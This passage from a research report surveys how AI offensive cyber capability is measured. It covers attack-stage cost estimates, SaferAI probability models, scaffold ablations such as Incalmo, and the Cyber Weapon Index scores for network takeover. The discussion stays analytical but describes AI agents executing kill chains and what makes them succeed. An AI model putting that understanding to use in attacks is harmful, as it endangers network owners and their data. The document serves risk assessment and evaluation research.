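To check the bottlenecks they had found in incident data, Rodriguez and colleagues recruited ten of Google's offensive security experts. The experts studied thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, and estimated the working days and other expenses that a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. For every attack, a second expert either made separate estimates or commented on the first expert's. The researchers converted the days into dollars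 at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
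| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

Preparing the malicious software and studying the target were the most common bottlenecks. The averages can depend heavily on a single case. Without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage attack, the average cost of the actions-on-objectives stage falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

A 10% threshold is low for a chain of seven stages, because if every stage cost the same, each would account for about 14% of the total and all seven would count as bottlenecks. The experts' estimates gave 34 bottlenecks across thirteen attacks, an average of 2.6 per attack. A bottleneck here is a stage with a large share of the cost, which may or may not be the stage that limits the attacker.

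The shares also show how much AI could save at any one stage. In an attack with the average shares, making weaponization free would cut the total cost by 36%, and making both weaponization and reconnaissance free would cut it by 55%. A collapse in costs would therefore require savings at most stages. But for an attacker who can't find the right expert at any price, AI that supplies the missing skill could be worth far more than the estimated saving. The estimates don't reflect this because the conversion to dollars uses the same daily rate for rare expertise and routine work.

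The estimates also leave out the chance of failure. The experts estimated the cost of repeating what the original attackers had achieved, but most people who try a stage may fail even if it is cheap to attempt.

### An early test and where scores stand now

For the last two steps of the method, Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished security challenges from the company Pattern Labs, allowing it up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11, including four of the eight easy ones but only one of the twelve hard ones. It often made simple syntax errors or got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

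The model solved 40% of the challenges that involved avoiding detection, its best result. The researchers link this skill mainly to installation and command and control, which the experts had rated as the two cheapest stages. The model solved 30% of the challenges in malware development, which belongs to the most expensive stage, but only 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. AI is therefore not always best at the skills that cost attackers most.

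The study appeared in March 2025, and its score is now out of date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a success rate of 60% for an AI at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That figure comes from a test that has an agent carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Scores on separate puzzles and on a whole attack aren't directly comparable, but an agent that often mistyped commands or got stuck in loops is very unlikely to have reached 60% on a task that long.

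### How likely each step is to succeed

SaferAI's approach uses probabilities instead of costs. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present nine risk models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a state that steals weapons designs. Each model multiplies four factors:

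$$\text{annual harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

In one model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, criminals copy and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. The assumptions for the case without AI are that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed technically, and that each success causes about $0.8 million of damage. The total damage is roughly $102 million a year.

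To estimate an attack's probability of success, SaferAI divides it into ATT&CK tactics. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compares this to fault tree analysis. Where a step has several possible techniques, the paper distinguishes an OR gate, for an attacker who can try them all, from a CHOICE gate, for one who has to pick. The usual OR rules for fault trees and attack trees differ in the same way.

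Murray and colleagues decided against full attack trees because no single network represents a whole class of targets, data on particular networks are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers. In their simpler models, an attack succeeds only if every included tactic succeeds. Touzet and colleagues recommended minimal cut sets as a starting point, but these would add little here because they would mostly repeat the list of steps.

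#### From test scores to probabilities

The next task was to connect AI test results to these factors. SaferAI used two benchmarks: Cybench, which consists of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. Experts imagined an AI that could solve all the tasks up to a certain level of difficulty, and estimated how likely each step of the attack would then be to succeed. In the resulting Bayesian network, every factor depends on a benchmark result $B$, and each step $s_i$ also depends on the success of the one before it:

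$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine of them made these estimates for the ransomware model. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

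This took too long to repeat for all nine models. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five security experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare them with the human experts. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm.

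#### What the models found

In seven of the nine models, AI from late 2025 raised the expected harm. The exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. According to Murray and colleagues, the average also fell because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the very high values. The two exceptions are therefore weak evidence that AI makes any attacker less dangerous.

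None of the four factors was the main reason for the increase in every model, and the number of attempts was never the largest contributor. The three tactics that gained most from AI were execution (running malicious code), impact (disrupting systems or destroying data) and initial access. The more detailed results add lateral movement (spreading to other computers) and privilege escalation (gaining greater control of a system). Initial access was among the largest contributors in many models, but in some its estimated chance of success fell.

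### Where AI helps and what limits the attack

The ranking of tactics shows where AI makes a difference, which is not the same as showing what limits the attack. Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method for dividing a total change fairly among the factors that produced it. Because their factors multiply, the credit for factor $i$ takes a simple form:

$$\phi_i = \log \frac{u_i}{b_i}$$

Here $b_i$ is the factor's average value without AI and $u_i$ is its average value with AI. A step whose success rate rises from 10% to 20% gets the same credit as one whose rate rises from 40% to 80%, because both double. A step that stays at 30% gets no credit, even though it stops 70% of the attacks that reach it.

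The ransomware model contains an example. The table compares the baseline with the simulated experts' most likely values for AI from late 2025 and for an AI that can reliably solve both benchmarks:

| Step | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
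| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays the ransom | 30% | 34% | 30% |

Getting paid is the step attackers are least likely to complete, and AI hardly changes their chances. The simulated experts explained that payment depends on the victim's finances, backups, insurance and policies, which attackers can't control with AI. The strongest AI improves the chances of initial access far more, although that step was already twice as likely to succeed as payment.

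Whether payment is the limit also depends on the top event. If the top event is criminals making money, payment matters a great deal, because their income would more than triple if every victim paid. The model, however, measures harm to victims, which includes an average of $650,000 in recovery costs whether or not they pay. If every victim paid, the average damage would rise by less than half, from $815,000 to $1.2 million.

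The differences between most of the other steps are too small to rank them. For execution with AI from late 2025, the simulated experts' estimates range from 10% at the 5th percentile to 92% at the 95th. The fall from 61% to 60% for a more capable AI makes no sense in itself and suggests how noisy the figures are.

### Where the experts disagreed

The human experts' reasons are more informative about layers than their numerical estimates. Some thought AI would bring in few new ransomware groups because the hardest barrier is getting an established criminal organisation to accept them. One such organisation had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to manage without such a partner, but the reply was that victims take a ransom threat seriously only from a group with a reputation. Acceptance and reputation both belong to the operator, so a better model would not supply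 them.

Experts also disagreed about what happens once attackers are inside a network. Some thought success then depends mainly on how well the defender has set up the system. Others expected AI to help a good deal, because most small companies configure their defences badly. Payment was among the steps they disagreed about most, because nobody knew whether an AI that is good at coding would also be good at negotiating.

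The simulated experts disagreed along similar lines. According to Murray and colleagues, the experts' main dispute over the number of attackers was whether technical expertise or organisation and resources are "the binding constraint". The simulated experts agreed more about lateral movement, where nearly all thought the layout of the victim's network matters more than the attacker's skill. These arguments suggest that the operator or the target could be the limit, but the final figures combine both with everything else that affects a step.

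The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's should usually give a wider range. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the group's and the width of its range averaged 0.38, and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it.

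Murray and colleagues "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making". They think the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first, but even the comparisons need further validation because the simulated experts are experimental. The models leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI.

Multiplying many estimates together adds another source of error. Anterola and colleagues multiply SaferAI's values for the separate steps and get a success rate of 8.4%, compared with 60% in the test of a whole attack. The two figures differ partly in what they describe, since SaferAI's values are for criminals attacking real companies, while the test used a simulated network, a fixed entry point and a newer AI. But small differences at each step also compound quickly. If nine steps each succeed 76% of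 the time, all nine succeed in about 8% of attempts. Raising each step's rate to 94.5% brings the overall rate to 60%.

### Why the estimates don't separate model and scaffold

Neither study measures the model and the scaffold separately. Google's experts estimated the cost of attacks by a person without AI, so their figures involve neither a model nor a scaffold. Rodriguez and colleagues ran the 50 challenges with two scaffolds, their own and Pattern Labs', to make sure the results were consistent, but they report a single set of scores and no comparison between the scaffolds. The test also limited the model to 30 commands, so a failure could mean that the model lacked the skill or that it ran out of turns.

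SaferAI's experts estimated what would follow if an AI could solve a given task, regardless of what made it able to. One of the two scores that represent AI from late 2025 belongs to Codex CLI, a coding agent that combines OpenAI's o3 model with a scaffold. If a better scaffold raised this score, the estimates would change in the same way as if a better model had raised it.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that benchmark scores can understate an AI's capabilities if testers put too little effort into eliciting them. A weak scaffold, for example, would lower the estimates for many steps and risk models at once, like a common-cause failure. Murray and colleagues expect that if analysts added the probability of such understatement to the network, it would matter more than any other parameter.

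## Experiments that change the model or the scaffold separately

Experiments can separate the effects of the model and the scaffold, which the expert estimates combine. Researchers run one model on the same tasks in two scaffolds, and if the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the scaffold made the difference. Running two models in one scaffold measures the effect of the model in the same way. A crossed design does both by testing every model in every scaffold. An ablation removes or replaces one component and leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

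### What a swap measures

Let $P(m,s)$ be the success rate of model $m$ in scaffold $s$. Replacing $s$ with another scaffold, $s'$, changes the success rate by

$$\Delta = P(m,s') - P(m,s)$$

The flight-booking agent described earlier is a series system of independent parts, so its success rate is the product of the rates for the model, the scaffold and the payment tool ($p_m$, $p_s$ and $p_t$). In that case,

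$$\Delta = p_m\,p_t\,(p_{s'} - p_s)$$

The factor $p_m\,p_t$ is the scaffold's Birnbaum importance, so the experiment measures only the product of that importance and the size of the improvement. A large effect may mean that the scaffold has high importance, or just that one of the two scaffolds was very poor.

The effect of improving one layer also depends on the other layers. Raising the scaffold's rate from 60% to 80% adds 19 percentage points to the booking agent's success rate if the model is right 95% of the time, but only 10 points if the model is right half the time. Statisticians call this an interaction. It appears here even though the parts work independently, because their success rates multiply. It disappears if researchers compare ratios instead of percentage points, since the better scaffold raises the success rate by a third with either model.

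Removing a component is closer to risk achievement worth, which assumes that the component is certain to fail. Removing it can show that it is necessary, but finding the binding constraint requires comparing a working version with a better one.

### Incalmo

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind on simulated attacks. Incalmo is a system for red teaming, in which an organisation attacks its own network to find weaknesses. It places an abstraction layer and some supporting services between the model and the network.

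The researchers built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 computers each. They compared Incalmo with a prompted baseline, which used the same model (Claude Sonnet 4) and a prompt written with an expert's help, but no abstraction layer. A system succeeded on a network if it obtained at least one critical asset. Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks and the baseline on 3. On 28 networks, Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts.

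For the ablation, Singer and colleagues used ten of the networks and ten models, ranging from small ones such as GPT-4o mini to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version tested | Networks on which it succeeded (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| Without the supporting services | 1 to 5 fewer than the full system |
| Without the abstraction layer | 0 with every model |
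| Full system, smaller models only | 9 between them |
| Prompted baseline, larger models only | 2 between them |

Singer and colleagues conclude that the abstraction layer matters more than the size of the model. Part of their evidence is lopsided, because they removed the layer completely but only swapped the model for other working models. In the last two rows of the table, which make a fairer comparison, smaller models with the layer still did far better than larger models without it.

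The abstraction layer includes prewritten software that does much of the work, so removing it takes away tools and human expertise as well as the scaffold. In a further test on three networks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on all three when it had to do the work of all the prewritten software itself, but succeeded on all three when it had to replace only one particular part.

The ten models date from 2024 to mid-2025, and what limited them may not limit newer ones. An AI at the level of Claude Mythos Preview had the 60% success rate mentioned earlier on a 32-step simulated attack, which suggests that strong models now need much less help. That test used a different network and scaffold, so it doesn't show how much Incalmo's abstraction layer would add today. Incalmo's test networks also had no active defenders, so the target was unlikely to be the limiting layer.

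### Crossing models with scaffolds on ordinary tasks

A crossed experiment on harmless computer work ranks the layers the other way round. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had an AI system improve a very simple coding harness over ten rounds. It used GPT-5.4 and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of work done through a command line. They then put other models into the original and the improved harness without further changes:

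| Model | Original harness | Improved harness | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 |

The better harness added 5 to 10 points in these four cases, while switching models changed the score by up to 33 points in the original harness and 35 in the improved one. The models ranked in the same order in both. This is consistent with the Incalmo result, because every model solved a good share of the tasks even in the original harness, whereas no model in the Incalmo ablation succeeded anywhere without the abstraction layer.

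*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger scaffold effects for some models. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. Starace published the hypotheses before collecting the data, then tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 of the questions, three times each. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a plan and then carries it out.

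On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 56% and 84% depending on the scaffold, a gap of 28 points. GPT-5.5's scores differed by 6 points. The Opus figures exclude runs that a fault in the connection to the model may have spoiled. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points.

Tools also complicate the result, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Those two scaffolds gave Opus almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct, so most of the 28-point gap is between agents that differed in both tools and scaffold. Starace acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two effects. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, are better evidence of an effect from the scaffold alone. On the easier questions, it did clearly worse when it had to plan first than when it worked with a planner and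 rater, with the same tools in both cases.

Other crossed tests have found effects of a similar size. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports on three models in four scaffolds on a customer-service benchmark. Changing only the scaffold raised GPT-4o's success rate from 40% to 67%, but each combination had 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so the difference amounts to four tasks.

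#### Whether better models depend less on the scaffold

Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Among the three Claude models, the prediction held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the most capable model, was the most sensitive.

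Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives some support to the original prediction. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers the effect especially large for weaker models. Lin and colleagues' results were more mixed. At its medium and extra-high reasoning settings, GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points from the improved harness, less than any of the other three models. But the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gained only about half as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash.

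One possible explanation is that a model can be too weak to use a scaffold, or so strong that it hardly needs one. Scaffolds would then help most between these extremes, and the tasks where they help most would get harder as models improve. None of these studies tested this directly, but it would explain why Opus needed little help with easy questions and seemed to gain a lot on hard ones.

### When changing the scaffold makes little difference

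More elaborate scaffolds don't always do better. Critics suspected that METR's simple scaffolds were limiting models, and that commercial coding agents would show longer time horizons (the length of task an agent completes half the time). METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

Neither commercial scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, was significantly better than METR's own scaffolds. To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher repeatedly drew random samples from the results and compared the time horizons in each. Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's other scaffold, Triframe, in only 14.5%. Allowing Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

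One reason may be that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the agents' work. In METR's tests the agents worked alone, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. The finding therefore applies to unattended agents, and a scaffold that adds nothing in such a test could still help a skilled operator.

*General Agent Evaluation* ran a larger experiment, crossing five agent architectures with five models on six benchmarks, including software engineering, customer service and research. Changing the architecture moved a model's results by up to 12 percentage points, but overall performance again depended mostly on the model.

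The improved harness from Lin and colleagues also lost most of its advantage on other tasks. It raised GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified by only 0.4 points, from 75.2% to 75.6%, compared with a gain of 7.3 points on the benchmark used to develop it, although it used 12% fewer tokens. Similarly, Vats and Golev tested two models with three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found large differences in token use but small differences in pass rates.

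### When the grader makes the difference

A difference between scaffolds may also come from the test itself. The best-documented case concerns the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built to compare agents more consistently. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs.

Scaffolds made for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. They did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark about reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on a software benchmark. The best scaffold also depended on the model. In a test of web navigation, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI models with SeeAct. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company's models.

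The leaderboard's results for an airline customer-service benchmark seemed to fit the same pattern. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the general-purpose scaffold trailed a specialised one by 13 percentage points across nine models. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to the grader, which ran only if a conversation ended in a particular way. It graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's conversations but only 51% of the general-purpose one's, and the leaderboard recorded the ungraded ones as failures.

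Liu graded the missing conversations under the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agent. The general scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which left the scaffolds tied. Much of that gain came from lookup tasks, which an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change to the database, the rate rose from 28% to 33%. The corrected scores therefore remove the evidence for a large gap, but they don't prove that the scaffolds are equally good.

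The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning in October 2026, but left the scores unchanged. Liu also found that the leaderboard had counted some costs twice. This affected 44 of the 94 entries with available logs and was more common with some scaffolds than others. Cost comparisons between scaffolds can therefore be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

### How much of the variation belongs to each layer

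Variance decomposition uses all the combinations of model and scaffold in a dataset at once. It divides the differences in performance into a share due to the model, a share due to the scaffold, and a share due to particular pairs that do better or worse than expected from the separate effects of their model and scaffold.

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) applied this to SWE-bench Verified. Among models that had run in at least two scaffolds, and scaffolds that had run at least two models, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular combination of the two for 5%. The ranking of two models reversed between scaffolds in only 2 of 15 comparisons, and the gap between the models was small in both.

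This restriction was necessary because 93 models had run in only one scaffold, and 39 scaffolds had run only one model. If a scaffold appears with just one model, the data can't separate their effects, and the split between them depends mostly on the statistical model's starting assumptions. Using only runs with a single disclosed model also changed the shares, to 68% for the model, 24% for the scaffold and 7% for the pair.

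Data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are less clear. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) could not determine whether models or scaffolds had the larger lasting effect across the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, and put the probability at about 50% either way. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the same leaderboard and think the choice of scaffold can sometimes be nearly as informative as the choice of model. Like the variances that Zhang and colleagues compared, these results depend on which models and scaffolds the data include. For example, adding several weak models would increase the share of variation attributed to models, even if the scaffolds stayed the same.

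Hardy and colleagues also asked how reliably a benchmark ranks models. They define reliability as

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MS}}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_T\,n_S}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. The terms $\sigma^2_{MT}$ and $\sigma^2_{MS}$ measure how much a model's advantage depends on the task and the scaffold, $\sigma^2_e$ is the remaining variation, and $n_T$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. The effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves the models' ranking unchanged.

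With unlimited tasks, the terms that contain $n_T$ vanish, but $\sigma^2_{MS}/n_S$ remains, where $\sigma^2_{MS}$ measures how much a model's advantage varies between scaffolds. If $\sigma^2_{MS}$ equals the variance between models, a benchmark with two scaffolds can't exceed a reliability of 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, however many tasks it has. On the web navigation benchmark, testing the models in more scaffolds would help more than adding tasks, since even unlimited tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

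The same data can be used to rank complete systems well. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for pairs of model and scaffold, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for models. An evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that one agent is better than another without knowing which layer makes it better.

Scaffolds also affect which tasks an agent solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model. Two scaffolds with equal average scores may therefore fail at different tasks, which matters in an attack because one failed stage can stop the whole chain. However, the estimates come from only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and the data include the airline benchmark that Liu found to be partly ungraded.

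### Taking a scaffold apart

Ablations can also test individual parts of the scaffold. Lin and colleagues kept GPT-5.4 fixed and added four parts of their improved harness, one at a time, to the original harness. The parts were long-term memory, tools, middleware (software that manages the agent's run between the model's steps) and the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
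|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| With new memory only | 75.3% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| With new tools only | 73.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| With new middleware only | 71.9% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| With new system prompt only | 67.4% | 78.2% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

Barbaste and colleagues cite this ablation as evidence that tools, middleware and memory matter more than the prompt. They also say the improved harness scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but the original paper gives 75.6%.

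The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues infer that the parts interact, partly because several of them make the agent recheck its work and use up its time. The overall figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the full harness also includes the new prompt, which lowered the score when added alone. Counting the prompt's effect reduces the sum to 8.8 points, and the remaining 1.5-point difference amounts to little more than one task.

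The medium tasks provide better evidence. The separate effects of the four parts add up to 18.1 points there, but the full harness gained only 10. On the hard tasks, memory alone beat the full harness by 10 points, or three tasks. A developer who looked only at the overall score would keep all four parts and lose some of the benefit on the hard tasks.

The table also shows why the order of improvements matters. Adding better memory to the original harness gains 5.6 points overall. Adding it after the other three parts have been improved might gain more or less than that, but the experiment doesn't include a harness with only those three improved. Lin and colleagues report six of the 16 possible combinations of old and new versions of the four parts.

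### Dividing credit and blame

Shapley values, which Murray and colleagues used to divide the effect of AI among the steps of an attack, can also divide an improvement among an agent's parts. The benchmark CapaBench applies them to the modules of an agent. For two layers, the scaffold's share is its average effect before and after the model upgrade:

$$\phi_{\text{scaffold}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[P(m,s') - P(m,s)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[P(m',s') - P(m',s)]$$

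In an earlier example, upgrading both the model and the scaffold raised a booking agent's success rate from 20% to 65%. Each upgrade added 40 percentage points if made first and 5 if made second, so each has a Shapley value of 22.5, the average of the two. The method's main appeal is that these values add up to the full improvement of 45 points.

The same Shapley values would result if the success rate stayed at 20% until both upgrades were made, then rose to 65%. Each upgrade would add nothing if made first and 45 points if made second, so the average would again be 22.5, even though improving either layer alone was almost enough in the previous case. Finding the binding constraint therefore requires the success rates of all four combinations, which can't be recovered from the Shapley values.

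The method also requires a result for every combination of old and new parts, so four parts need 16 tests and ten need 1,024. Leaderboards seldom have such complete data, and even a controlled update can change too much at once. In February 2026, Epoch AI announced a major upgrade on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that changed the scaffolding, the test environments and the token limits together. Scores rose significantly, but nobody can divide that rise among the three changes without further tests.

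Another approach is to read the record of a failed run and work out what went wrong. Lin and colleagues measured how well an AI system could do this. Before each round of changes, the system examined earlier runs, diagnosed the failures and predicted which tasks its edits would fix and which they would break. Lin and colleagues then checked these predictions against the results of the next round.

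| Prediction | Predictions that came true | Actual changes it predicted | The same figures for random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks an edit would fix | 33.7% | 51.4% | 6.5% and 10.6% |
| Tasks an edit would break | 11.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% and 5.4% |

The system was about five times as accurate as guessing when it predicted which tasks its edits would fix, but two out of three of those predictions were wrong. It failed to predict almost nine in ten of the tasks its edits broke. A wrong prediction doesn't always mean a wrong diagnosis, since the system could have found the right cause and written a poor fix, or the agent could have succeeded or failed by chance. Even so, an explanation based only on logs is much weaker evidence about the limiting layer than an experiment that changes the layer.

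Logs also tend to contain several possible causes of failure. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to analyse runs on three benchmarks and found an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. On two of those benchmarks, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failures. A failed run can fall into both categories, and an agent that met an obstacle might have failed even without it.

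Some failures can't be attributed to a single component. In one of the benchmarks, the task instructions told the agent to return a blank answer if it couldn't find the information, while the scaffold told it to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Models sometimes tried to follow both and submitted their explanation for not answering as the answer, which lowered their scores. Either instruction would have worked alone, and changing either one could have fixed the problem.

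## Tests of models alone compared with tests of whole systems

A failed run is easier to interpret when it involves fewer parts. A model-only test therefore gives the model a task, a way to enter commands and little else, so a difference between two models' scores comes mainly from the models themselves.

No test removes the scaffold entirely. If $P(m,s)$ is again the success rate of model $m$ in scaffold $s$, a model-only test measures $P(m,s_0)$, where $s_0$ is a bare scaffold. Someone using the model for real can pick whichever scaffold suits it best. The test therefore understates what the model could do by

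$$G(m) = \max_s P(m,s) - P(m,s_0)$$

A model-only test would still rank models correctly if $G$ were the same for all of them. But $G$ probably varies, since the crossed experiments found that some models gain much more from a better scaffold than others.

### What model-only tests do well

A fixed, simple setup makes results comparable over time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives each model the same simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task in its "narrow" cyber tests, which are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* used these tests to measure the length of task that leading models complete 80% of the time. As of February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate would be of little use if the scaffold had changed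 with each new model, because better scaffolds could have caused the increase.

AISI accepts that the simple scaffold and the token limit lower the scores, but without the limit, success rates would be too high for it to calculate a time horizon. The restrictions make the test less accurate as a measure of what a model can do, but more useful for comparing models.

Model-only tests are also cheap because they involve few combinations. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long run in a simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, ten runs for each of 18 models would cost $15,300. Repeating those runs in each of ten scaffolds would cost $153,000, not counting the cost of building the scaffolds.

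### The Cyber Weapon Index

The US consulting firm Booz Allen published a large test of models alone in September 2026. For the Cyber Weapon Index, described in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the firm tested nine American and nine Chinese models. Each model controlled one computer and issued commands one at a time, with no menu of tools or other scaffolding. Booz Allen wanted to isolate "the model's native capability", and repeated each test to allow for variation between runs.

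The index is the average of two scores. For the Vulnerability Research Score (VRS), models looked for flaws in two pieces of compiled software without seeing the source code. One was a small program with a flaw the testers had planted, and the other was a large software library in real use with a previously unknown flaw.

The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far a model gets through an attack on a defended, company-style network. Its seven stages run from reconnaissance to administrator control of the whole network. Each model attempted the attack with and without a stolen employee credential. Booz Allen scored the attempts using network traffic and security logs rather than the model's own account of what it had done.

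| Model | VRS | KCAS | Furthest stage reached | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Objective | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Objective | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Lateral movement | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Objective | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Lateral movement | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Objective | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Credential access | 36 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 | 45 | Lateral movement | 34 |
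| Nemotron-Ultra | 29 | 36 | Foothold | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 34 | Lateral movement | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 34 | Initial access | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 34 | Credential access | 17 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0 | 31 | Initial access | 15 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0 | 31 | Initial access | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | Initial access | 13 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 22 | Initial access | 11 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 | 19 | Initial access | 9 |
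| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 9 | None | 4 |

Four of the 18 models took control of the network, but Booz Allen writes that only one can carry out the full chain. The starting point seems to explain the difference. Mythos took control in every attempt that started with a credential, and it was the only model to do so without one. The other three needed a credential to get in. Changing the top event from "the model controls the network" to "the model controls the network, starting from outside" cuts the count from four to one.

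The furthest stage a model reaches is also a poor guide to its KCAS. Claude Opus 4.8 never got past credential access but scored 50, while GLM-5.2 reached the objective and scored 47. A model that reliably gets halfway can presumably outscore one that occasionally finishes, although Booz Allen doesn't publish how many points each stage earns.

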